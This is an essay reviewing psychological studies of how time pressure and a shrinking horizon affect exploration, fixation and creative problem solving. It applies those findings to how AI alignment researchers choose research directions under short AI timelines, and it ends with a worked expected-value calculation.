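# How deadline pressure affects exploration and creative problem solving, and what this suggests about research under short AI timelines

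## What counts as time pressure, exploration and creativity

Time pressure is the feeling of having too little time for the work at hand. Psychologists have studied it for about half a century, mostly in laboratories, where students choose between gambles or flats against a clock. Organisational researchers have studied it in offices, often by questionnaire. Much of this research is about whether people who are short of time stop looking for new options, and how the quality of their ideas changes. The question is also a practical one for researchers in AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) who expect AI systems that could transform the economy to arrive within a few years. They have to decide which lines of work to take up, keep or drop while the work can still matter.

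Researchers use "time pressure" and "creativity" to mean very different things. "Time pressure" can mean having less than half a second to press a key, or a month of heavy demands at work. Some studies measure "creativity" by asking people to list uses for a brick, others by asking managers for their opinion of a subordinate. A result about one kind of time pressure or creativity may not hold for another. In *The effects of time pressure on managerial decision making*, Maule and Summers (2016) reviewed the laboratory literature and found no research on whether the effects of time pressure hold for experienced managers making decisions at work.

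### Four ways to be short of time

The shortest time limits apply to individual decisions. In *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty*, Wu, Schulz and colleagues (2022) had people choose repeatedly among four options with unknown average payoffs, a task called a four-armed bandit. In some rounds, participants could take as long as they liked. In others, they had 400 milliseconds per choice, and a late answer earned nothing. Every round had 20 choices, so the limit reduced the time to think about each choice but not the number of choices.

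A researcher whose paper is due on Friday at midnight faces a different problem, which is a deadline. A deadline is a time after which the work counts for less or not at all. Before then, she can spend a whole hour on one decision if she takes that hour from something else.

Other people have no particular date to fear and simply have too much to do this week, and probably next week too. This is what surveys of employees usually measure. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *A New Perspective on Time Pressure and Creativity*, take time pressure to be insufficient time to complete one's tasks, and they measured it by agreement with statements such as "I need more hours in the day to get my work done". (The scarcity mindset is a further claim, that having less time or money than one needs changes how a person attends and chooses.)

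Finally, a person can run short of chances to use what she learns. Mehlhorn, Newell and colleagues (2015), in *Unpacking the Exploration–Exploitation Tradeoff*, describe a visitor who spends a few days in a city full of restaurants. On the first evening, a new restaurant is worth trying partly because she could go back. On the last evening she no longer has that reason, even if she has plenty of time to choose. Her horizon is the number of choices or the amount of time she expects to have left. Experimenters vary it directly in the Horizon Task, in which people play short games with either one free choice or six. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans*, a drug study that used the task, explains that people with one choice cannot benefit from anything they learn, whereas with six it can be worth using the early choices to learn about the lesser-known option.

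Chess shows how far these shortages can come apart. Suppose Anna plays one-minute games online and has two hundred more of them ahead of her this month. She gets a second or so per move. She also has every reason to try an opening she has never played, since a loss costs her little and whatever she learns will serve in the next game. Boris is playing the last game of his career with two hours on his clock. He can think for twenty minutes about one move, but an unfamiliar opening will teach him nothing that he can use in another game. Anna is short of seconds and rich in chances, and Boris is the reverse. A theory that predicts the same behaviour from both, merely because both are "short of time", has gone wrong somewhere. (Boris can still learn things within the game, for instance that his opponent handles endgames badly. A horizon is always a horizon for some particular kind of learning.)

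Anna may not feel hurried if she has played thousands of these games, so her time limit is distinct from the pressure she feels. In *Time-pressure perception and decision making*, Ordóñez, Benson and Pittarello (2015) treat time constraints as deadlines, whether external or self-imposed, and felt pressure as a judgement of the time a task requires against the time available. They compare several formulas for that judgement. Suppose one person has ten minutes for a twenty-minute job and another has ten hours for a twenty-hour job. They should feel equally pressed if people judge by the ratio of time required to time available, but the second should feel much more pressed if people judge by the difference, which is ten hours instead of ten minutes. A relative difference formula expresses that gap as a proportion.

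Maule and Summers asked 220 professionals, most of them managers, to describe a recent decision made in a hurry, then asked separately how far the time had fallen short and how pressured they had felt. They say most laboratory studies ask about felt pressure only to check that the time limit produced it. A "short" time limit also has no standard length. *Testing Conditions and Creative Performance* (Said-Metwaly, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues, 2019) pooled experiments on time limits in creativity tasks and found the tasks so different that minutes made little sense as a common unit. It coded each condition as short or long by comparison with the other condition in the same study, and "long" could mean no limit at all.

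### Exploration and exploitation

Exploration is trying options whose value is uncertain in order to learn about them. Exploitation is choosing the option that looks best based on current knowledge. A diner exploits when she orders her usual dish and explores when she orders an unfamiliar one to find out whether it is good.

In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, the organisation theorist James March (1991) gave the classic account of this distinction. Exploration includes search, experimentation, play and discovery, while exploitation includes refinement, efficiency and execution. A firm that only explores runs many experiments but develops few of them, and one that only exploits may become very good at something second-rate. March thought exploration was more vulnerable because its returns are less certain, come later and tend to occur further from whoever did the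 exploring. For example, he noted that basic research has less certain outcomes and longer time horizons than product development.

It can be hard to tell whether a given person is exploring or exploiting. Mehlhorn and colleagues found that the literature defines the two in different ways. Researchers who study animal foraging tend to go by behaviour, so a hummingbird explores when it moves between patches of flowers and exploits when it stays. Researchers on reinforcement learning (learning from reward by trial and error) go by what the person or animal knows, and count choosing a more uncertain or less valued option as exploration. Others go by whether the choice yields information or reward. Some experiments separate these by having participants choose in each round between watching which of two lights comes on, which earns nothing, and betting on a light, which gives no feedback. Most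 choices outside the laboratory yield some information and some reward.

The choice of definition matters for research careers because counting switches can mistake exploitation for exploration. A research direction is a line of work with its own question and methods, pursued through several projects, and a pivot is a move from one direction to another before finishing or refuting the first. Under the behavioural definition, every pivot is exploration because the researcher has switched. But a researcher who pivots because the new direction already looks like the safest choice, and all her colleagues say so, is exploiting, and the direction she left may have been the exploratory one.

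Mehlhorn and colleagues conclude that exploration and exploitation are best thought of as points on a continuum, and that where a behaviour falls depends on the level at which one looks at it. For example, a scientist who has stayed with one direction for six years but tries a new technique every month is exploiting on the scale of years and exploring on the scale of months. To test whether deadlines reduce exploration, one therefore has to specify the level first.

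People can also explore in more than one way. In random exploration, the chooser is inconsistent. The usual model, which *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* describes, adds noise to the estimated value of each option, so a less promising option sometimes gets the highest value. In directed exploration, the chooser deliberately favors the options she knows least about. Wu and colleagues describe this as a bonus in proportion to uncertainty. If a diner's usual dish scores 8, and an untried one has an estimated value of 6 plus a bonus of 3 for being unknown, she orders the untried dish. To do this she needs to keep track of what she doesn't know, which may take more effort than choosing erratically. This is one reason to suspect that time pressure affects the two kinds of exploration differently.

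### Creativity and how researchers measure it

According to *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, by far the most common definition of creativity requires an idea or product to be both novel and useful. This excludes a random string of letters, which is useless, and a copy of last year's bicycle, which isn't new. The paper argues for adding a third requirement, modeled on the patent office's rule against inventions that would be obvious to someone in the trade. Because novelty comes in degrees, some researchers distinguish radical creativity (a break with existing practice) from incremental creativity (a useful adaptation of it).

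The definition is awkward to turn into a number. Kim and Runco, in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, propose a weighted geometric mean of originality and effectiveness. Suppose the random string scores 10 for originality and 0 for effectiveness, while an idea scores 5 on both. Both have an ordinary average of 5. With equal weights, the geometric mean (the square root of the product) is 0 for the string and 5 for the idea, which fits a definition that requires both originality and effectiveness.

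Most studies use cruder measures. The most common is the divergent-thinking test, which asks for as many answers as possible to an open question. For example, someone asked what one can do with a brick might write: build a wall, build a barbecue, edge a flower bed, prop a door open, hold down papers, grind it into red pigment. Fluency is the number of answers, here 6. Flexibility is the number of categories they fall into, here perhaps 3 (building, weighing things down, making colour). Originality is often the number of uncommon answers. Suppose an answer counts as uncommon if fewer than 5 people in a sample of 100 gave it. If 1 person wrote "red pigment" and at least 5 people gave each of the others, originality is 1.

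These scores measure how readily people produce answers and how rare those answers are within one sample. Said-Metwaly and colleagues describe such tests as a way to assess one aspect of creative potential. A high score doesn't show that someone can tell a good idea from a bad one, or would spend two years working on a good one. The three scores hardly measure usefulness. Someone who writes thirty answers is also more likely to include a rare one than someone who writes six, so the originality score partly measures fluency unless the scorer corrects for the number of answers.

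Insight problems have a single right answer that most people can reach only by seeing the problem differently. In the best-known one, the psychologist Karl Duncker gave people a candle, matches and a box of tacks and asked them to fix the candle to a wall. The solution is to empty the box and tack it up as a shelf. Scoring is easy because the experimenter already knows the answer. But a scientist usually doesn't know the answer to her problem, or whether it has one, and much of her skill lies in choosing the problem.

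Another approach is the consensual assessment technique, which the psychologist Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982. Participants produce a story, a poem, a collage or a piece of music, and experts in the field rate how creative each one is. This comes closer to the definition, since experts can weigh value as well as novelty. But the ratings provide little information about how participants developed their ideas. The products are also small, taking an afternoon at most, and experts can only apply their current standards, so they may misjudge ideas that would change those standards.

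Workplace studies mostly rely on supervisors to judge creativity. Zhang and colleagues had them rate each employee on a seven-point scale for statements such as "This employee is a good source of highly creative ideas". Supervisors see months of real work, which laboratory studies can't offer. But they miss ideas that employees were too busy to share, and their ratings probably reflect how much they like the employee and how well he presents his work. In diary studies, employees write each evening about what they did and how hurried they were, and either they or the researchers judge how much creative thinking the day contained. The same person often reports both the pressure and the creativity, so a bad mood can affect both reports. Daily diaries also can't show whether an idea turned out to be important or worthless years later.

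None of these measures is the correct one that the others approximate. Said-Metwaly, Van den Noortgate and Kyndt (2017), in *Approaches to Measuring Creativity*, reviewed the instruments and called the measurement of creativity unsettled, with serious conceptual and statistical shortcomings. For the question of research directions, the most worrying gap is probably that most of these measures stop within hours or weeks, while a research programme can take years to show its worth.

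### AI timelines

A person's AI timeline is a probability distribution over when a stated level of AI will arrive. Someone might put 15% on arrival within two years, 50% within five and 75% within fifteen, leaving 25% for later or never. The stated level matters because the same person may expect an AI that can do most of a programmer's job and one that can run a research laboratory unaided to arrive many years apart. Timelines are short when much of the probability falls within a few years.

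Experiments with time limits may not show how short AI timelines affect research, because deadlines vary a lot. *The Effects of Time Pressure on Managerial Decision Making* (Summers and Maule, 2020) lists some of the ways they differ: whether the person set the deadline herself, how far the time falls short, what happens if she misses it, how flexible it is, what else competes for her time, and how pressured she feels. An AI timeline is unusual in nearly all of these ways.

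Nobody set the deadline implied by a short AI timeline, so nobody can extend it. It is years away, whereas laboratory deadlines are seconds or minutes away, and a researcher can hardly sustain a ten-minute burst of urgency for five years. She doesn't know the date, so she can't know how far her time falls short, or whether it falls short at all. A new model or forecast can cut her estimate by two years in a week or add three, while participants in psychology experiments don't see their time limit change from four minutes to nine. The stakes are also much higher. A participant who runs out of time loses a small payment, but many people who worry about short timelines think the outcome could be catastrophic for everyone.

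Alignment researchers also share roughly the same forecast, because they read the same arguments and update on the same news. If one of them drops a slow research direction, others may continue it, but nobody will if they all drop it at the same time for the same reason. Experiments on people deciding alone don't capture this effect.

A short AI timeline is only loosely a deadline, since some work will keep its value after the AI arrives and some will lose all of it. Of the four shortages, it most resembles the shortage of chances. If a new direction takes two years to show whether it is any good, a researcher who expects to have five years can try two in turn and have one year left to use what she found. She doesn't have to choose a project within a week. She may also feel hurried or take on more work than she can do, but these are reactions to the forecast, and they can differ completely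 between two people with the same forecast.

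## How a shortage of time narrows attention and fixes thinking

A researcher who feels hurried may notice less around her and stop looking for alternatives sooner. Psychologists disagree about why. Some think pressure narrows attention. Others think people switch to quicker methods to suit the time they have, or simply want the matter settled. These explanations overlap but don't always predict the same choice.

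### Using fewer cues

Easterbrook (1959), in *The Effect of Emotion on Cue Utilization and the Organization of Behavior*, proposed that emotional arousal reduces the range of cues that a person or animal uses. A cue is anything in the surroundings that can guide behaviour. The paper draws on about sixty earlier studies, with subjects ranging from hungry rats to telegraph operators, and reports no new experiments. In some of the studies, people tracked a target while watching for signals off to the side. Aroused people were better at tracking the target but worse at noticing the signals.

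This explains how arousal can both help and harm. Suppose a driver is late for a train. At first she stops noticing the billboards, and her driving improves. If she becomes more agitated, she may also miss a cyclist coming out of a side street. Someone looking for a new approach has a harder task than the driver because they don't know in advance which cues matter. For example, a strange reading in a control sample looks like a nuisance until someone works out what caused it.

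Much of Easterbrook's evidence concerns hunger and emotion, so applying it to deadlines assumes that time pressure works like other kinds of arousal. *Time Pressure, Performance, and Awareness of Group Members in Co-acting Groups* (Baumann, 1998) tested the idea with an actual shortage of time. Participants solved anagrams alongside two others doing the same. Everyone had the same amount of time, but the number of anagrams they received was 75%, 100% or 150% of the average number completed in a pilot study. Baumann then asked each participant what the other two looked like and how well they had done.

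People with the most anagrams knew less about the others' appearance than those with the fewest, scoring 12.9 on average against 19.1. They were also less confident in their estimates of how well the others had done, but those estimates were not significantly less accurate. This fits the claim that people under pressure stop noticing irrelevant cues first. But the participants knew that the others' performance would matter, because Baumann had already asked about it after a practice round, and researchers rarely get such a hint.

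### Attending to what finishes the task

Steven Karau and Janice Kelly applied the same idea to groups in 1992. According to their attentional focus model, members of a group with too little time attend to whatever seems most central to finishing the task, neglect the rest, including each other, and mostly want to be done. A group with a moderate amount of time considers a wide range of relevant points and cares about the quality of its work, while a group with far too much chats and strays from the task. Performance plotted against time pressure should therefore form an inverted U, with the best performance under moderate pressure.

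In a 1992 experiment, Karau and Kelly varied how long groups had for a task. By Baumann's account, performance followed an inverted U, and groups with less time spent less of their effort on social interaction. In *Effects of Time Pressure and Informational Access on Hidden Profile Solution*, Bowman (2002) summarises this experiment and a follow-up by the same pair as showing that hurried groups worked faster and kept closer to the task but produced less creative work.

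Baumann objected that having less time also makes a task harder. A group with ten minutes for a twenty-minute job will probably do worse even if its attention does not narrow. So his anagram experiment gave everyone the same amount of time and varied the number of anagrams, and the people with a moderate load still did best. However, he scored them by the share of their anagrams that they solved. Someone who can solve twenty gets 100% if she receives twenty and 67% if she receives thirty, wherever she directs her attention. To offset this, Baumann adjusted for scores in the practice round. He also adjusted for how difficult people found the task and how hard they tried. It is hard to tell whether that was enough.

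His participants also worked separately, so an inverted U can apparently arise without group discussion. A thesis from Texas Tech University, *A comparison of the performance of structured and unstructured groups* (1999), tested for the same curve in three-person groups solving logic problems. The quality of the groups' work differed between no, low and high time pressure, but did not follow the predicted curve.

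The experiments more relevant to research groups test whether a hurried group can overturn a mistaken view that its members share. They use what psychologists call a hidden profile. Suppose three people must choose between two drugs. All three know the same four advantages of drug 1. Drug 2 has six advantages, but each person knows only two of them, with no overlap. Everyone therefore arrives favouring drug 1 by four to two, although together they know enough to favour drug 2 by six to four. The group will discover this only if its members mention what they alone know.

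The attentional focus model seems to predict that time pressure will make this harder, since the shared information is the most prominent. The evidence is mixed:

- In his doctoral research, Karau, in *Group interaction and group decision-making*, found that time pressure led to worse decisions, but only when everyone started out strongly favouring the wrong drug.
- Kelly and Karau ran a similar experiment in 1999, which Bowman describes in detail. This time, pressure hurt groups with a mild preference for the wrong drug and tended to help those with a strong one.
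- Bowman gave three-person groups a strong initial lean towards the wrong drug, and those under low time pressure chose the right drug more often than those under high pressure.

Bowman gives good reasons to discount the surprising result from 1999. It only approached statistical significance, and the "hurried" groups had no time limit. Kelly and Karau told them to imagine being on a stressful team that needed to decide quickly. Groups in both conditions reported feeling little time pressure. Kelly and Karau also told the hurried groups to imagine reporting their decision to the company's president, which may have made them more careful.

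I therefore put more weight on the two experiments in which pressure made it harder to correct a strong shared mistake. But both are student theses that use the same sort of drug-marketing exercise. *Time Pressure and Team Performance* (Karau and Kelly, 2004) described the body of research on time pressure in groups as small but growing. Bowman also found that letting members keep their information sheets during the discussion, with labels showing which facts only they had, helped more groups find the right drug.

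### Working faster, dropping information and changing the rule

Narrowing attention can also be a sensible response to having less time. *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1986) assumes that people choose a decision method by weighing its accuracy against the effort it takes. The paper measures effort by counting the elementary steps in each method, such as reading a value or comparing two numbers.

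Suppose a student has to choose between three thesis topics. She scores each from 0 to 10 on three attributes and gives the attributes different weights.

| Topic | Importance (0.5) | Feasibility (0.3) | Fit with her skills (0.2) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 9 | 9 | 7.5 |
| B | 8 | 3 | 4 | 5.7 |
| C | 7 | 8 | 5 | 6.9 |

The most thorough method multiplies each score by its weight, adds up the results for each topic and picks the highest total. It takes nine multiplications, six additions and two comparisons, and leads to topic A. A lexicographic rule compares the topics only on the most important attribute. It takes two comparisons and leads to topic B. Elimination by aspects goes through the attributes in order of importance and drops any topic that scores below a cutoff. With a cutoff of 7, it drops topic A for its importance score and topic B for its feasibility score,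 which leaves topic C. She could defend any of the three rules, but each leads her to a different thesis topic.

Payne and colleagues simulated ten such rules, including one that chose at random. No single shortcut did well in every kind of choice. But when time was limited, several shortcuts were clearly more accurate than the thorough method, probably because a shortcut gets further before time runs out. If the student runs out of time after totalling only topic C, she has nothing to compare it with, whereas the lexicographic rule would have given her an answer long before.

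They then recorded which information people looked at on a computer while choosing, and found that people adapted to time pressure much as the simulation indicated they should. These experiments, published in 1988, are the source of a well-known sequence of responses to time pressure. People who are slightly short of time do the same thing faster. If that isn't enough, they skip the less important information. Under severe pressure, they change how they decide, and compare the options on one attribute at a time instead of evaluating each option as a whole.

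*The Effect of Time Pressure on Risky Financial Decisions* (Wegier and Spaniol, 2015) shows that a mild time limit may change people's choices very little. In the experiment, 40 students chose between a certain sum and a gamble, each with a time limit that had been long enough for three quarters of their practice choices. They took 2.7 seconds per choice on average, compared with 4.6 seconds without the limit, but gambled about as often overall. Under the limit, they were slightly more willing to gamble for gains (40% of choices instead of 34%, which was not quite significant) and slightly less willing to gamble to avoid losses (32% instead of 38%).

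People don't always adapt well to time pressure. *When time is money* reports experiments on opportunity-cost time pressure, where people lose something by taking longer, even though there is no cutoff. Participants mostly adapted, but their expected payoff was lower when they were told to aim for accuracy than when the goal was to save effort. A plausible explanation is that people aiming for accuracy kept deliberating after it had stopped being worth the delay. Time in research usually runs out in this gradual way, so a conscientious researcher may well spend too long comparing directions.

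### Settling on early information

The social psychologists Arie Kruglanski and Tallie Freund thought that motivation mattered as well as attention. Someone under time pressure wants a definite answer and may care less about which answer it is. Psychologists now call this wish the need for closure. It tends to make people accept an early answer and stop considering alternatives. Kruglanski and Freund (1983) call this freezing in *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*.

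Kruglanski and Freund ran three experiments, with 200 high school students and 144 trainee teachers in Israel, on three familiar errors of judgement. One was the primacy effect. If people hear that a man is intelligent and hard-working, and then that he is stubborn and envious, they tend to think better of him than people who hear the same words in the opposite order. The other two were ethnic stereotyping and anchoring, in which people's estimates stay too close to the first number they saw. The experiments varied how hurried the participants were and how much they feared that someone would evaluate their judgement and find it wrong.

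They predicted that time pressure would increase all three errors, that fear of being wrong would reduce them, and that time pressure would matter more among people who feared being wrong. The last prediction makes sense if people who don't expect anyone to check their answer settle early anyway, so that hurrying them changes little. The results supported the main predictions about time pressure and fear of error.

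Hurried people may simply not take in the later information, in which case the primacy effect isn't evidence about what they want. *The Freezing and Unfreezing of Impressional Primacy* (1985) helps address this objection with three further experiments on first impressions, only one of which used time pressure. In the other two, the experimenters increased the wish for a clear-cut answer by asking for a single overall judgement of a person instead of judgements on several dimensions. The primacy effect grew in all three, so wanting a simple answer seems to be enough to strengthen it. However, only one of the three experiments provides direct evidence about time pressure, and none is an independent replication, because Kruglanski and Freund also worked on these experiments.

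### Repeating a practised method

Abraham Luchins published the classic demonstration of fixation on a method, his water-jar experiments, in 1942. He asked people to measure out a target amount of water using three jars of fixed size. In one problem, jars A, B and C hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the target is 100. The solution is to fill B, then pour from it to fill A once, which leaves 106, and C twice, which leaves 100. In symbols, this is B − A − 2C.

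After several problems with the same solution, Luchins gave people one with jars A, B and C, which held 23, 49 and 3 units, and a target of 20. The practised formula, B − A − 2C, works, since 49 − 23 − 6 = 20, but it is much quicker to fill A and pour off C, since 23 − 3 = 20. Most people who had done the practice problems used the long method, while people who came to the problem fresh usually found the short one. Luchins also included a problem with jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and a target of 25. The formula gives 42, and the answer is again A − C. Many of the practised people failed to solve it, although it is easier than the problems they had just done.

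Luchins also presented the problems as a speed test, and people then relied even more on the long, practised method. This result is closely relevant to hurried researchers, but a speed test makes people worry about their scores as well as leaving them short of time. On Kruglanski and Freund's account, fear of being wrong should have made people more open to alternatives. The discrepancy may arise because the long method gives the right answer to most of these problems, so someone afraid of mistakes has no reason to look for another.

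Using the long method was also not obviously a mistake. Someone who already knows a formula can apply it in a few seconds, while looking for a shorter one takes time and may turn up nothing. Repeating the formula under a time limit is therefore reasonable on the problem with the target of 20. It hurts people only on the problem with the target of 25, where the formula fails and they keep trying it. A familiar research method can likewise work or fail on a new problem, and it may take a year to find out which.

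More recent evidence for this kind of fixation is limited. Wegier and Spaniol describe an earlier study in which people rated gambles either for how attractive they were or for how much they would pay to play them, two tasks that call for different strategies. Some participants failed to switch strategies under time pressure. This fits Luchins's result and counts against the view that hurried people always adapt, though many others may have switched without difficulty.

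### Whether to stay with an approach

Suppose a biologist has spent two years on a method that has produced slow progress. Her grant ends in six months, and a colleague mentions an alternative that nobody in the lab has tried.

Luchins's experiments suggest that she will keep using her method without seriously considering the alternative, especially if her method still gives results. If Easterbrook is right, she is also less likely to notice small signs that her method is failing or that the alternative would do better. The attentional focus model implies that her group will spend its meetings on finishing the current work, so her colleague, who may be the only person who knows why the alternative is promising, may never get to explain it. In their literature review, *Time Pressure, Performance, and Productivity*, Moore and Tenney (2012) similarly concluded that time pressure generally impairs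 performance because it limits exploration and makes people rely more on well-learned strategies and rules of thumb.

The need for closure leads to a slightly different prediction, that she will keep to her first verdict. If she formed a good opinion of her method early on, she will stay with it. But if she had switched to a new method a month ago and the first experiment had gone badly, the same tendency could make her reject it after that single result.

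The work of Payne and colleagues suggests that under enough pressure she will compare the two methods only on whatever matters most to her, which won't necessarily favour the familiar one. If she cares most about having something to publish within six months, she will probably choose the familiar method. If she cares most about how important the results could be, she may switch to the new method without asking whether she has the skills or equipment to make it work.

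## Exploring with little time to decide, and with few chances left

A biologist whose grant ends in six months may stay with her old method because she is too hurried to think properly about a new one. A better reason would be that six months is too short to get much use out of a new method, even if it works. Her colleagues would see the same behaviour in both cases. Psychologists can separate the two causes in the laboratory by reducing either the time for each decision or the number of decisions while holding the other constant.

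### The bandit task

Most of these experiments use a bandit task, named after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine. The participant learns how well an option pays only by choosing it, and each time she tries one she is unsure about, she gives up a chance to choose the option that has paid best so far.

Suppose a player is choosing between keys on a keyboard. The Q key has given her 52, 49 and 55 points, and the W key gave her 44 the one time she pressed it. Q looks better, but a single result is weak evidence, and W's true average could be 60. She may press W because she knows so little about it (directed exploration) or because her choices are somewhat erratic (random exploration). Either way, she learns something about W. Researchers can't tell from one key press which kind of exploration she was doing, so they have to infer it from the pattern of many choices.

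It is hard to tell whether people are avoiding the unknown or seeking points, because they soon know most about the options they like. After fifteen choices, the key that gives the most points is usually also the most familiar, so people with either motive will press it. A good experiment therefore has to vary how many points an option gives separately from how much people know about it.

### Choosing in 400 milliseconds

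Wu and colleagues recruited 99 people online to choose among four keys. Each person played 40 rounds, half with unlimited time and half with at most 400 milliseconds per choice. In some rounds, all four keys had the same average reward and differed only in how much their rewards varied. In others, two keys had a higher average reward than the other two, and each pair had one steady and one variable key.

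Under the time limit, people were more likely to press the key they had just pressed. The odds ratio was 1.40 (95% interval 1.22 to 1.58), so someone who repeated half of her choices with unlimited time would repeat about 58% of them under the limit. Their choices within a round were also slightly less varied, though the interval for this effect only just excluded zero. Their earnings fell noticeably but modestly, by 0.19 on a scale where a tenfold increase in the variance of the payouts lowered earnings by 0.24.

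How people treated uncertainty is easiest to see in the rounds where all four keys had the same average. In those rounds, people were more likely to choose the most variable key with unlimited time than under the time limit (odds ratio 1.44, interval 1.12 to 1.86). This could reflect exploration, since the average of a variable key takes longer to learn, but it could also reflect a liking for gambles.

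To separate the reasons for a choice, Wu and colleagues fitted a model that gives each key a score:

Q = α(m + βs) + γd

Here m is the payout a person should expect from the key, given what she has seen so far, and s is her remaining uncertainty about it, measured as a standard deviation. d is 1 for the key she pressed last and 0 for the others. She is more likely, but not certain, to choose a key with a higher score. The three Greek letters describe the person. If β is large, she gives unfamiliar keys a large bonus, which is directed exploration. If α is small, her choices depend only weakly on payout and uncertainty, which counts as random exploration in the model. If γ is large, she tends to press the same key again regardless of what it has paid.

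| Parameter | Unlimited time | 400 milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| α, how closely choices follow payout and uncertainty | 9.21 | 7.31 |
| β, bonus for uncertainty | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| γ, pull of the last choice | 1.58 | 1.91 |

The change in β, the weight given to uncertainty, is large enough to reverse some choices. Suppose a familiar key has an expected payout of 0.50 and an uncertainty of 0.20 (the model rescales both to run from 0 to 1), while a less familiar key has an expected payout of 0.44 and an uncertainty of 0.50. When β is 0.26, the less familiar key scores slightly higher (0.570 to 0.552), but when β is 0.16, the familiar key does (0.532 to 0.520).

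The time limit reduced exploration mostly early in the round. With unlimited time, people briefly favoured the keys they knew least about, around their third choice. Under the limit, this preference almost disappeared, and people kept more strictly to familiar keys later in the round.

The lower α suggests that choices became more random under the time limit, yet they also became less varied. The likely explanation is that hurried people often repeated keys that had given low payouts. With unlimited time, people were more likely to repeat a choice after a high payout than after a low one, and under the limit this difference shrank. Repeating a low-payout choice doesn't follow value, so it can lower α without the person trying anything new. A rise in "random exploration" in this technical sense therefore doesn't show that people tried more options.

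The size of the effect on β also depends on the model. In *Under pressure*, Wu, Schulz and colleagues (2019) had already analysed the same 99 people's choices and found that the uncertainty bonus turned negative under the limit (−0.10, compared with 0.26 with unlimited time). That would mean hurried people avoided unknown options, whereas the 2022 analysis suggests only that they were less drawn to them. The earlier model used different assumptions about how people learn from payouts and had no term for repeating the last choice. Someone who keeps pressing one key also avoids unfamiliar ones, so without that term a habit can look like a dislike of the unknown. The 2022 figure is probably more reliable.

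### Whether the change is a sensible economy

Wu and colleagues think people were adapting sensibly to the time limit. Tracking uncertainty takes effort, while repeating the last choice takes hardly any, so it makes sense to drop the most demanding calculation first when time is short. Psychologists call behaviour resource-rational if it makes the best use of limited time, memory and attention, even when someone with unlimited capacity would do better.

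Response times support the idea that thinking about uncertainty takes effort. People took longer to choose a key when they were more uncertain about it, and longer still when they were uncertain about all four. They chose quickly when a key had a clearly higher expected reward. Under the time limit, uncertainty slowed them down less, as one would expect if they were paying less attention to it.

It is less clear that they struck the right balance. In the limited-time rounds, people with a larger uncertainty bonus tended to earn more, so giving up directed exploration may have reduced earnings, though perhaps quick thinkers both explored more and earned more. But a late answer earned nothing, and someone who tried to weigh up four uncertain keys in 400 milliseconds might have missed the limit often enough to earn even less. Some of the repetition may also have had little to do with thinking,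 because pressing the same key again is physically quicker than finding another.

Other kinds of mental strain have a similar effect. In *Humans adaptively resolve the explore-exploit dilemma under cognitive constraints*, Brown, Hallquist and colleagues (2022) had 95 students choose, without time pressure, between segments of a circle, each of which paid a nickel with a fixed probability between 0.35 and 0.65. The circle had four or eight segments, and past outcomes either stayed on the screen or disappeared, in which case students had to remember them. When the task was easy, students explored more than a simulated player designed to maximise its winnings. When they had more segments or more to remember, they explored less and kept choosing segments that had paid.

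If people with capacity to spare explore too much, exploring less under strain isn't necessarily a loss, because it might bring them closer to the right amount. But strain doesn't explain the whole drop. Students had 30 free choices whether there were four segments or eight, so with eight they had fewer choices per segment in which to use what they learned, and even a player with a perfect memory would have had less reason to explore.

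People also avoid the unknown when they have plenty of time and nothing to gain by playing safe. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* describes a task designed to show this. In it, 194 people explored four tables, each with two decks of coloured cards, to learn which deck on each table had more of a given colour. On each turn they chose between two of the tables and turned over a card. They earned nothing while exploring, but at a random point a test began that paid 25 cents for each correct answer.

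People usually chose the table they were less sure about, which is the best way to learn. But when they knew very little about either table, on roughly a fifth of turns, they chose the one they knew slightly better. They also tended to return to the table they had just explored, and made these repeat choices faster.

People who more often sought out the less certain table did better on the test. They also tended to avoid that table when they knew little about either one. Among people who sought uncertainty equally often, though, those who avoided it more did worse. So avoidance seems to hurt performance, but good learners may accept this to keep the task manageable. Similarly, a newcomer to a research field might do well to stay with one topic until she understands it, even though she knows less about the others. A retreat to the familiar is therefore not necessarily a sign of haste.

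### Studies that find more exploration under strain

The literature that Wu and colleagues review doesn't all point the same way. In some experiments, people under mental load chose less consistently and picked the best option less often. In others, both people and monkeys became keener on uncertain options under time pressure. Against these, Wu and colleagues cite experiments in which hurried people repeated old choices even when this led to costly mistakes. They also cite one in which time pressure made people prefer a known payoff to an uncertain one when they stood to gain, and the reverse when they stood to lose. (The gamblers in Wegier and Spaniol's experiment leaned slightly the other way on both counts.)

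Some of this disagreement arises because researchers use "exploration" to mean several things. If a study counts inconsistent choices as exploration, people who make more mistakes will appear to explore more. Their mistakes may lead them to try unfamiliar options, but regardless of how much they could learn from them.

Other studies measure people's taste for risk. Someone who knows that a gamble pays 100 or nothing on a coin toss learns nothing useful by taking it, so her choice is weak evidence of whether she would explore something unfamiliar.

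Wu and colleagues suggest that people can also respond to the same pressure in different ways. Some decide faster and on less evidence, which makes their choices more erratic, while others repeat their previous choice. The first response would increase random exploration, and the second would reduce all exploration. Which response appears in an experiment probably depends on the task. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, people did both, but they repeated themselves enough to make their choices less varied.

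The evidence that a tight time limit reduces directed exploration is therefore reasonable but narrow. The most direct evidence comes from 99 people who had less than half a second for each key press and could win but not lose. Wu and colleagues also say they can't tell whether the limit changed how people explored or how much they learned from each payout.

### When too few turns remain

None of this applies to someone who has enough time for each decision but few decisions left. In that case, exploring less can be correct, and a small calculation shows when.

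Suppose a person chooses each turn between a known option that gives 6 points and an option she hasn't tried. The untried option has a 0.2 probability of giving 10 points every turn, and otherwise gives 0 every turn. One try is enough to find out which. If n turns remain and she never tries it, she gets 6n points.

If she tries it on the first turn, there are two cases. With probability 0.2 it is good, and she keeps it for all n turns and gets 10n. With probability 0.8 it is bad, so she gets nothing on the first turn and goes back to the known option for the other n − 1 turns. Her expected total is

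0.2 × 10n + 0.8 × 6(n − 1) = 6.8n − 4.8.

This is more than 6n only if 0.8n is more than 4.8, that is, if more than 6 turns remain.

| Turns left | Never trying | Trying once and keeping the better option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 18 | 15.6 |
| 6 | 36 | 36 |
| 7 | 42 | 42.8 |
| 20 | 120 | 131.2 |

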